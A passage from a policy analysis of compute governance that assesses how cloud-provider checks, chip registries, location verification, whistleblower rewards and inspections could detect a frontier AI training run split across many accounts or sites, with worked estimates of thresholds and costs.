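For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first limit at 10^24, so that if a developer divides a run into many jobs, the algorithm doesn't discard the small ones before anyone has added them up. An H100 at peak speed would need about 280,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a company that rents 32 of them for a year would count as potentially training. The bandwidth limit would match the best available links between accelerators, so even a short job on a few well-connected servers might reach it.

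This method filters workloads by size more than it recognises training. It can work from the hardware order and the rental period, which are hard for a tenant to falsify, and it doesn't need the chip readings that telemetry classifiers use. However, it can give a large weather simulation the same label as a training run. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect some innocent customers than miss a dangerous model.

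### Adding up a customer's jobs

The second algorithm starts from a customer's identity. It gathers the jobs that this customer is running or has submitted, drops the ones labelled non-training, and goes through every stretch of time that the rest cover. For each stretch it adds up:

- jobs that follow one another
- jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data
- combinations of the two

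If any of these sums reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined jobs exceed a speed limit, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

The speed limit comes from the fifth premise. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that nobody who stays under it can train a frontier model in less than three to four years. In 3.5 years there are about 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, so for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP the limit is

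R = 10^26 / (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second

That corresponds to roughly 900 H100s at peak speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, those chips would need almost nine years.

The limit depends heavily on the threshold and on how long regulators want a secret run to take. The table gives the number of H100s that, at peak speed, would finish a run at the threshold in the time shown.

| Legal threshold | 100 days | 18 months | 3.5 years |
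|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,700 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,170 | 210 | 90 |

With the speed limit set this way, the test on the total adds very little. A customer that stays below 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second needs at least 3.5 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so anyone who gets there sooner has already broken the speed limit. In practice, the scheme would mean inspecting every customer that uses more than about 900 H100s on one job or several connected jobs. That is close to the 760 H100s that trigger the US export rule of November 2026, so some data centres abroad already have to watch for orders of this size from Chinese companies.

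The algorithm needs minor changes before anyone could use it. As written, it checks every possible subset of a customer's jobs, and 60 jobs have more than 10^18 subsets. A program could avoid this by first grouping the jobs that exchange data and then looking for the largest chain of consecutive jobs.

The limit on exchanged data is harder to set. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates and reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude. In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters has updates of 200 gigabytes each. At 10 seconds per step, a 100-day run has 864,000 steps, so a replica that synchronised at every step would send about 173,000 terabytes. Reducing that by three orders of magnitude would give a limit of about 173 terabytes.

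A replica that sends a full update every 500 steps would send about 350 terabytes during the run, so the algorithm would connect it to the other replicas. With compression like Covenant-72B's, it would send only 2 to 5 terabytes. To detect it, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 20 gigabytes a day, which a customer could exceed by copying ordinary files between its own clusters.

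### A 100-day run in five parts

Suppose a developer splits a 10^26 FLOP training run into five equal parts and wants to finish in 100 days. At 40% utilisation, it needs about 29,000 H100s in total. Seferis and Fist use each job's "theoretical" operations, presumably what the chips could do at peak speed, so a part that actually performs 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 5 × 10^25.

| | Five jobs in turn | Five jobs at once |
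|---|---|---|
| H100s in each job | 29,000 | 5,800 |
| Length of each job | 20 days | 100 days |
| Operations counted for each job | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Peak speed of each job | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second | 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Multiple of the speed limit | 32 | 6 |

In both versions, the first algorithm labels all five jobs as training, because each job is far above the limits for total operations and speed, and machines built for this work have fast links.

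If all five jobs belong to one known customer, the second algorithm also succeeds. In the sequential version, the first job breaks the speed limit by itself, so the algorithm can mark the customer when the developer submits that job, before the second one exists. In the parallel version, each of the five jobs breaks the limit, and the algorithm can add them together because data passes between them.

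If the developer uses five company names with no visible connection, the algorithm runs once for each name and never adds the five jobs together. It still marks all five customers for inspection, because each job is above the speed limit. But an inspector who visits one of them finds a job of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the legal threshold, so the model appears to be exempt from reporting. The algorithm can add the jobs together only if the identity checks reveal their common owner.

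Even the speed limit fails if a run is split among enough customer names. About 32 apparently unrelated customers with some 900 H100s each could do the same work while each stayed within the limit. Seferis and Fist could partly fix this by also starting from the traffic and adding up connected jobs, regardless of who owns them. Providers would then have to share traffic records as well as customer lists, and the number of pairs to compare would grow quickly, as it does when linking accounts.

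### Counting the companies that could host a part

A scheme like this needs every relevant provider to take part, so the number of providers matters more than Seferis and Fist acknowledge. They expected fewer than ten and said the exact number was not significant.

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) has the broadest count of companies that rent out AI chips, at 323, compared with 124 in the first survey in the series. It reviewed 77 of them and gave medals to only 19. The ratings measure qualities such as reliability and support, so a company can score well without having enough chips for a frontier run. A stricter list from the research firm Gartner includes 17 providers of cloud AI infrastructure, according to *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner’s Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Tencent are among them, and it's hard to imagine either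 sending customer reports to a US regulator.

Ownership of the chips is much more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If those five cooperated, the scheme would cover most of the capacity that a large run could use. But Epoch AI also estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at that time, so the remaining 29% would be equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s, far more than the 29,000 that the example needs.

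The premise also counts only companies that could host a whole frontier run, but a developer that splits a run needs only companies that can host a part. The Carnegie Endowment describes two recent cases of offshore renting that give an idea of the sizes available, though neither was a split run. Tencent arranged to use 15,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips through a Japanese provider, and another customer used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in an Indonesian data centre. Since a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, the first order is equivalent to roughly 34,000 H100s, enough for the entire 100-day run. The second is equivalent to about 5,200, nearly enough for one of the run's five parts.

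The chip shortage makes splitting harder. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the supply of chips for rent had "gone to zero". A developer that wants thousands of chips from each of several providers in the same month may not find them. That obstacle would disappear if supply caught up with demand.

### Records, names and reports

The second premise, that providers can record what the algorithms need, is the most secure of the five. The first algorithm needs the number and type of chips, the length of the rental and the speed of the network, all of which a provider knows when it accepts the order. The size limits don't depend on workload classifiers, which Ansari warns lose accuracy when a developer spreads training over several providers.

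A "workload" is hard to define when a customer rents whole machines for a year, because the customer may run hundreds of jobs on them while the provider sees only one long reservation. The provider can treat the reservation as a single job, which is simple and errs on the side of caution, but then it cannot tell a lab that trained one large model from one that trained fifty small ones.

Traffic between jobs is harder to track when rival companies host the two ends because, as Ansari points out, each provider's records stop at its own boundary. These records also omit developers that own their chips.

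The third premise requires only that cloud providers can verify their customers' identities. Seferis and Fist overstated the law when they wrote that providers already have to do so. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, US providers had no binding duty to verify identities. The export rule of November 2026 has since introduced one for some customers of overseas data centres. Ansari considers these checks technically straightforward for any single provider. The difficulty is coordinating between providers, since a customer turned away by one company can take smaller orders to several others.

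Providers may also report different customers for the same chips. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. The smaller company would report Microsoft as the user of those chips, while Microsoft would report its own customer. A regulator that added the two reports would count the same chips twice. If Microsoft didn't report, the regulator would see only Microsoft's name and not the customer's.

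On the fourth premise, Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers share reports only to a limited extent and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. They suggest protecting privacy by reporting an identifier for each customer instead of a legal name. This works only if every provider gives the same company the same identifier. If each provider made up its own, a regulator could not tell that customer 4017 at one provider was customer 88 at another. Someone would therefore have to keep and protect a common register that matches identifiers to companies and their beneficial owners.

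Ansari cites the rescinded US executive order as evidence that cloud companies can report large jobs without great administrative difficulty. But nobody has tested whether such reports stay accurate and complete when a customer is trying to deceive the provider. When Egan and Heim proposed customer checks in 2023, they treated cooperation among providers, and between providers and the government, as a condition for limiting evasion, and three years later that condition is still mostly unmet.

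### Whether a disguise can only add

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer who masks a training job can add fake activity to it, but can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. If the real job exceeds the limits, the disguised job will too.

This argument is convincing for total operations. When researchers disguised training from telemetry detectors, it usually ran more slowly, so a developer who disguised a run would have to order more chip time, and the first algorithm measures the size of that order.

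The other two numbers are less fixed than the argument assumes, because they depend on how the developer trains. Using more accounts or training for longer lowers the speed each job needs, and low-communication training lowers the bandwidth needed between sites. These methods split the run rather than mask it, but they weaken the claim that the three numbers can never go down.

A developer can also reduce the total computation used in training. Ansari summarises four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos found in compute thresholds, including transferring abilities from an existing larger model and shifting computation from training to the moment when the model answers a question. The algorithms would then correctly report a smaller training run, but the model might be just as capable.

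The argument also guarantees only that a disguised run gets flagged, along with large chatbots, simulations and everything else of that size. An inspector then has to see through the disguise, and Seferis and Fist say almost nothing about what the inspector would do. Telemetry classifiers would be more useful at this stage than as a first filter, because they would have far fewer customers to examine. But they caught most, but not all, unfamiliar disguises, so a disguised run could still pass inspection.

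### Honest customers above the limit

An inspection scheme can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. Seferis and Fist assume that false alarms would do little harm because few companies can afford frontier training, but a limit of 900 H100s also catches customers much smaller than those companies.

The trade press article *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) quotes Chris Campbell of the reseller World Wide Technology describing a one-year deal for 1,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips at about $45 million. Campbell was explaining how a reseller earns its commission, and nothing suggests that such a customer is training a frontier model. If a B300 is at least as fast as the older B200, the order is equivalent to at least 2,300 H100s, which is over two and a half times the speed limit.

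Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. That leaves about 12 million of the world's 16 million for everyone else. Companies like Google and Meta own much of that and use a large share of it themselves. If cloud companies rented out just a tenth of the 12 million in blocks of 1,000, they would have 1,200 customers above the limit. The tenth is a guess, and Seferis and Fist offer no estimate of their own, but it shows that the scheme could flag far more customers than there are frontier developers.

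That might still be manageable. Spending a week on each of 1,200 customers would keep about 27 inspectors busy for a year. A customer with 1,000 H100s pays around $17.5 million a year at $2 an hour per chip, so a week of questions would add little to its costs. For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, however, the speed limit falls to about 90 H100s, or about a dozen eight-chip servers. If the same capacity were rented out in blocks of 100, checking all 12,000 customers would take about 270 inspectors, and many of those customers would be start-ups and universities.

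A regulator could inspect far fewer customers by choosing only those that exceed both the speed limit and the legal threshold. A customer with 1,000 H100s running at peak speed takes more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so most honest customers of that size would never be inspected. The undivided run on 29,000 H100s would still qualify for inspection after about 40 days, with more than half of the training left.

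But this change would make false names much more effective. Each of the five parallel jobs in the example reaches only 5 × 10^25 FLOP by the algorithm's count, so none would be flagged if they ran under five unrelated names. The stricter version catches them because it flags jobs for speed alone. The regulator must either inspect many honest customers or rely heavily on identity checks, and better identity checks would let it inspect fewer customers.

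### How long a developer would wait

The speed limit constrains only developers in a hurry, but Seferis and Fist have a good argument that most of them are. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 47 over 3.5 years. No company competing for customers would spend that long on a run of 10^26 FLOP, because by the end others could train an equally capable model with roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

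A group that wants one particular capability, and doesn't care who else has it, might be more patient and less concerned about efficiency. The argument fits commercial developers best, and they also have the most to lose if someone catches them.

The same trend is also a problem for the scheme. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold each year, a fixed threshold soon misses it. Seferis and Fist reply that the algorithm stays valid and that regulators would only have to adjust the limits. The arithmetic does hold, but if regulators cut the threshold to a third each year, the speed limit would fall from 900 H100s to 300 after one year and 100 after two, and the number of honest customers above it would keep rising. Faster chips also reduce the number of machines that a given limit allows. The current limit of 900 H100s is equivalent to about 400 B200s.

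### Parts that hardly communicate

Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts of a run can train with almost no communication, like the separately trained experts described earlier, because the algorithm would have no traffic by which to connect parallel jobs. They add that detection would be even harder if the parts could also be small, so that a developer could split a run into a hundred jobs instead of ten. They ask governments to follow the research closely and think that regulators might then need hardware that can prove what it has computed.

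The speed limit makes this failure less serious. Five jobs of 5,800 H100s that exchange no data would each still exceed it, and inspectors would visit all five, even if the customers' names had nothing in common. However, the inspectors would lack evidence that the jobs belong together. They could at least ask where the data goes if the jobs were replicas that exchange updates, but with separately trained experts they would have to learn of the plan to merge them from the developer's files or an employee.

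Seferis and Fist base their confidence on evidence from 2023 and 2024. The experiments they cite used models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on four servers with eight accelerators each. Covenant-72B is more than 70 times as large as the biggest of those models, and its training cut communication much further.

Seferis and Fist also noted that the decentralised experiments were about a thousand times smaller than the state of the art, and this reassurance has held up better. Covenant-72B's run was still about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's, because the largest runs have grown too. But a developer trying to evade a threshold only needs to train at the scale of the threshold, not of the largest runs, and 10^26 FLOP is only about 200 times Covenant-72B's total.

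No one has publicly shown large-scale training with no communication between the parts. Covenant-72B's replicas sent little data, but they sent it throughout the run. Such a run falls between the case that Seferis and Fist can handle and the one they concede they cannot. A provider that knew both tenants and had a reason to compare them could probably find the link, but an algorithm with a fixed threshold for exchanged data would probably miss it.

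### Evasion as a game

Whether a developer tries to split a run also depends on what it expects the regulator to do. In June 2025, Moon and colleagues at the US research institute RAND published an analysis based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. Ansari reports that they recommend combining compute measurements with methods that don't rely on them, such as customer checks. An identity check doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so it can still work when every order is small. This fits the five-part example, in which measurements flagged the jobs but only an identity check could link them.

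Another possible signal in the RAND analysis is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Both training and inference consist largely of these operations, so the share seems more useful for detecting AI work disguised as a weather simulation than training disguised as running a chatbot.

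A much simpler game, with invented figures, shows how the chance of discovery needed to deter a developer depends on what it could lose. Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by keeping a run secret. If it would lose $25 million when the regulator found out, secrecy stops paying only when the chance of discovery exceeds 80%. If it would lose $200 million, that threshold falls to 10%. A scheme that misses most split runs could therefore still deter companies with a great deal to lose, provided the penalties are high and the companies believe they could be caught.

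Using more accounts may also increase the chance of discovery. If each account had a 10% chance of exposure, independent of the others, a run on five accounts would have a 41% chance of having at least one exposed. With 32 accounts, the chance would be 97%. These figures depend on the accounts being independent, which they probably aren't. If a gap in the identity checks lets one account through, it is likely to let the others through as well, and the chance for the whole run stays near 10%. Finding one account also doesn't reveal the rest unless the inspector can trace them from it.

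## Evidence from outside the cloud: chip records, insiders and inspections

Any scheme that relies on cloud companies may miss parts of a divided run, because a provider may refuse to report its customers and a developer that owns its machines has no provider. The remaining evidence comes from the chips, the people who buy and maintain them, the payments and the buildings. It can lead investigators to a machine or a person that can show that two machines are training the same model, though most of it doesn't show this directly.

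### Six countermeasures, rated

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates how well six countermeasures would work if governments adopted them. "Burden" is the cost to everyone who isn't secretly training a model.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
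| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registering clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The ratings are Robi Rahman's judgements, not measurements. He assumes a run spread across many small, privately owned sites, so the ratings apply less well to one split among a few rented clusters. He rates no measure above medium against a state.

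### Records of who holds the chips

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an accelerator. Fist and Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to help enforce export controls, but it has not yet been adopted.

A registry would count chips rather than jobs, and the earlier 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 29,000 H100s however the developer splits it. If the developer bought the chips through five companies, the registry would list five new owners with 5,800 chips each, and a regulator could ask each of them what the chips are for. If an uncooperative cloud company owned the chips, the registry would list only that company, but the regulator would at least know how much capacity the company has.

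Chips are also resold, and the record of a chip may end with its first buyer if nobody tracks later sales. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it is resold.

The main objection to a registry is that millions of chips are already in use. Epoch AI estimated the total at the end of 2025 to be equivalent to about 16 million H100s. A registry that missed 1% of that would leave the equivalent of 160,000 H100s unregistered, more than five times what is needed in the example. Newer training methods can also mix chip generations. Rahman warns that a developer could therefore add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and exceed a compute threshold without the regulator noticing.

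### Checking location by signal delay

A registry is more useful if someone can check it. In the most discussed method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

d_max = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time between sending the signal and receiving the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, which is consistent with Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than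 it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied its identity to a machine nearby.

Satellite positioning is less suitable than delay checks because its signals are easy to fake and often don't get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Delay checks may not need new hardware, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention.

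Rahman goes further, arguing that location checks on enough chips would rule out distributed training, because officials could find the sites, and a large group of chips that stopped replying would raise an alarm. The first reason is weaker than the second, because a delay of a few milliseconds only places a chip within hundreds of kilometres. Officials would still need registered addresses to find the building.

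Location checks help most with chips that someone has moved or hidden. They help less with a run split among ordinary data centres, because every chip could be where it should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

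### What exists and what needs new chips

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA staff told him the company could do the tracking required by the Chip Security Act, a bill he cosponsors. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

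The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to detect diverted chips, which could be signal checks, inspections or statements from companies. It covers chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not apply to an American developer's own machines in the United States. Congress is considering adding it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures that members of his committee want in the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

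Stronger controls need changes to the chips. With offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its licence. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Another proposal, the "fixed set", would allow high-bandwidth connections only within approved groups of chips. Low-communication training works over ordinary internet connections, which a limit on fast links might not affect, so Rahman's claim that the fixed set would directly block the communication such training depends on is doubtful.

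Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that those most needed to verify a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters and proofs of what a chip has computed, are the least mature. If manufacturers started now, chips with such features would become common between about 2032 and 2034, based on the development times Ansari cites.

### Counting memory as well as speed

A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require owners to register any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s. Rahman proposes also requiring them to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

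Each site normally holds a full copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site using them can stay below the speed limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

In Rahman's simulation, the extra limit reduces the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The developer could train the smaller model on more text, but with diminishing returns. A budget of 10^25 FLOP is enough to train the larger model on about 29 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on about 200, ten times the standard ratio, by the formula C = 6ND. The developer could instead split a larger model across several sites, with some loss of efficiency.

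Rahman estimates that the limit would force a developer to run about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%. Both figures come from the simulation, not experiments.

The cost figure also seems to depend on each site's internet speed. At 300 megabits per second instead of 100, the cheapest arrangement in Rahman's results already uses sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the limit would add nothing to the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP, although it would still keep the model small.

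Rahman rates the burden on others as low, because research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes of memory fall well below the limit. But a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200s has roughly 1,500 gigabytes and the speed of about 18 H100s, so it exceeds both limits. As such servers become common, many more owners would have to register.

The proposal matters mainly for small, privately owned sites. The 2,750 H100s needed for a quarter of the Llama run have 220,000 gigabytes of memory and would exceed either limit.

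### Why more sites need more people

Forcing a developer to use more sites also makes a run easier to detect, because someone has to rent, equip and maintain each one. One of Rahman's simulated runs, at the scale of the largest Llama model, uses 625 sites with 50 chips each. While training Llama, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures on 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 31,250 chips in the simulated run would have about 15 failures a day.

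A small team could deal with that in one building. Across 625 addresses, the developer would need technicians in many places, along with people to sign leases, arrange electricity and accept deliveries. Any of these people could become a witness. The developer would also make many more purchases, each of which leaves records with a supplier.

However, a technician who replaces a chip may not know what it was computing, so the number of people who understand the plan could grow much more slowly than the number of sites. The argument is weaker still for rented clusters, because the cloud companies' own staff do the repairs. In a run split among five cloud accounts, the best-informed witnesses would be the developer's researchers and whoever set up the companies that hold the accounts.

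### Paying people to report

Rahman's model for rewarding witnesses is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information and protects them from retaliation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three shared $83 million.

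Rewards on that scale depend on large fines. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, so the same percentages would give someone who exposed a hidden run $100,000 to $300,000. That may not be enough to persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career. A reward programme for reporting hidden training runs would probably need higher fines or a separate source of money.

The closest bill in Congress is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. It would set up a programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security offering financial awards, confidentiality and protection against retaliation, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an article from an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. Its latest status is "held at the desk", meaning the House has received it but not acted on it (wtfvote.us'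 *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The House has until early January 2027 to pass the Senate's version.

If it becomes law, the programme would reward only reports of illegal chip exports. It could expose a split training run on smuggled chips, but an employee who reported that an American developer had hidden a run on legally bought chips could not claim an award. Rahman recommends a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

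### Following purchases and payments

Investigators can also look for unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag these purchases and that governments compare them with customs records. A sudden rise in chip imports, well beyond what a region's known data centres need, would be a reason to investigate. In a divided run, several seemingly unrelated buyers might turn out to share a source of money.

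Many of the tools for gathering this evidence already exist. In the early 2010s, a bank's suspicious activity report uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks the buyers of American military equipment before and after delivery. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in chip shipments that they thought were likely to be diverted to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

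These methods catch people, but sometimes late. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions a smuggling ring that US authorities broke up after it had made $2.5 billion from chip sales. At Rahman's estimate of about $41,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, that sum would buy around 60,000 chips, twice as many as the 100-day run needs. Smugglers presumably charge more, so the ring probably sold fewer.

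Shell companies can hide the buyer, and customs records don't cover chips made locally. Investigators also need a reason to look. A company that smuggles chips has already broken the law when the chips arrive, but one that buys 5,000 chips in its own country and tells nobody what they are for may not have broken any law.

### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site with little warning. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can carry them out, and Rahman recommends them for AI. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, visiting 625 sites would take almost 35 years, so inspectors would need a tip, a purchase record or a registry entry to decide where to go.

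A visit to one site could still reveal a lot about the whole run. An inspector with access to the files could learn the model's size from the site's copy, and the addresses to which the site sends its updates could lead to the other sites. If the training records also showed how much text the whole run had processed, the inspector could calculate its total compute. In a sequential split, the second account would hold half-trained weights, and the tenant would have to explain where they came from.

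Finding one site doesn't stop the others. Google's decoupled method is designed to continue when a site fails, so Rahman advises inspecting the suspected sites at the same time.

Inspections also need an element of surprise. The Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" inspections, and Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that operators could move the evidence before inspectors arrived unless the visits were random or at very short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the practical point is sound. It applies even more to training than to smuggling, because an operator can stop a job and delete its files in minutes, while moving thousands of chips takes days.

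Inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers against a registry, much as nuclear inspectors check numbered seals on containers. Finding out what the chips did before the inspection is harder, because the owner can alter any log that today's chips keep.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues write that inspectors checking a treaty have to both account for what known data centres are doing and make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. They propose six layers of verification that rely on largely different kinds of evidence.

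| Layer | How it might expose a divided run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A log shows undeclared training | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Unexplained updates leave a site | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware near the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | A site does more work than it declared | Could fit existing chips; methods of analysis unfinished |
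| Whistleblower programmes | An insider reports the plan | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts conflict | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies find secret sites or purchases | Already used for other treaties |

Chip registries would support several layers, though they don't have one of their own. Location checks depend on features in or near the chip, and investigators could use purchase records as part of national intelligence work.

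Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built. When parts of a run are hidden, the first lead would probably have to come from a person, a purchase or a missing chip, because nobody can attach a power meter or a network tap to a site they don't know about. The three layers that rely on people are the ones that need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

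Insider reports are least certain when the suspect is a state. An American reward programme can't easily reach a technician at a foreign government's data centre, and that government could stop its employees from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, but the suspected government would have to let the interviewers in.

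## What monitoring costs in privacy and confidentiality

Most customers that a monitoring scheme watches have not split a training run, and they bear most of its costs.

| Cost | Who bears it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed personal data | Account holders, their staff and owners | Identity and ownership checks |
| Exposed trade secrets | AI developers and other large customers | Telemetry, traffic records and chip orders |
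| Wrongful suspicion | Customers with large, innocent jobs | Mistakes in classifying or linking jobs |
| Power for whoever holds the records | Every customer on the list | Pooling several providers' records |

The amount of personal data involved depends mainly on how many customers the checks cover. Cloud companies already hold identity documents and bank details, and some also keep cookies that show which websites a user has visited. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies already share customer records with other firms for purposes such as fraud prevention and marketing. Tracing an account's beneficial owners can also mean investigating people who have never used it. Such checks might be tolerable for a few dozen companies renting thousands of chips, but the US proposal of January 2024 would have required checks on every foreign customer, including someone renting one small server.

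### What "content-agnostic" readings give away

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari call their nine chip readings "content-agnostic" because the software doesn't read the model's weights, training data or settings. That is accurate, but someone with the readings could still learn about the model. They could estimate its maximum size from memory use, and the training run's start and end dates hint at when it might appear. Heim and colleagues warn that analysing some chip-level measurements could expose details of a customer's data.

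More detailed measurements reveal more about a job. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier method that slowed jobs at least 13-fold and sorted inference jobs into families with 87 to 93% accuracy.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recovered a network's design with a $3 magnetic sensor placed beside a graphics card's power cable. The card works through a network one operation at a time. Its current drops during the brief pause between operations, and each type of operation draws current in its own pattern. The researchers recorded 500 networks whose designs they knew and trained a classifier to recognise the operations. Other neural networks estimated the size of each layer, and a final calculation adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

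The method recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The team also rebuilt seven well-known image networks from their magnetic signals and trained the copies, which performed almost as well as the originals.

The attack needed quite a lot of help:

- a sensor within a few millimetres of the cable, taking 47,000 readings a second
- a query whose input size the attacker knew, large enough to keep the chip busy
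- earlier recordings from the same model of graphics card, or a similar one

It didn't recover the weights or the input data, because the signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the numbers. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues did recover weights, and then inputs, from power measurements of a simple network. But Maia and colleagues point out that such earlier attacks targeted small embedded processors, not graphics cards.

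A provider that reads the chips once a second could not use the magnetic method, since whole sequences of operations would pass between readings. But the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used to detect training still worked well at about 39,000 readings a second, nearly as fast as the sensor that revealed network designs. A developer would have reason to object to an auditor keeping the probe's recordings, even though a language model spread over thousands of chips would presumably be much harder to reconstruct than an image network on one card. To address this, the probe could classify each recording on the spot, report only "training" or "not training", and delete the recording.

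Slow readings are "content-agnostic" in the sense that nobody can read a customer's files from them, but they may still contain information a competitor would want.

### The customer who did nothing wrong

False alarms are likely to outnumber real cases because covert training is rare. The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on how the provider responds. Answering a few questions is a small burden, but a suspension can be expensive. A company renting 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays $336,000 a week, and a pause could also make it miss a deadline.

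A customer wrongly suspected of a large training run may have to clear itself by revealing the information it wanted to keep private. A drug company whose simulations resemble training, for example, might have to explain which molecules it is studying and why. A large firm can have its lawyers negotiate who sees the explanation, but a start-up may simply hand over the files to regain access to its chips.

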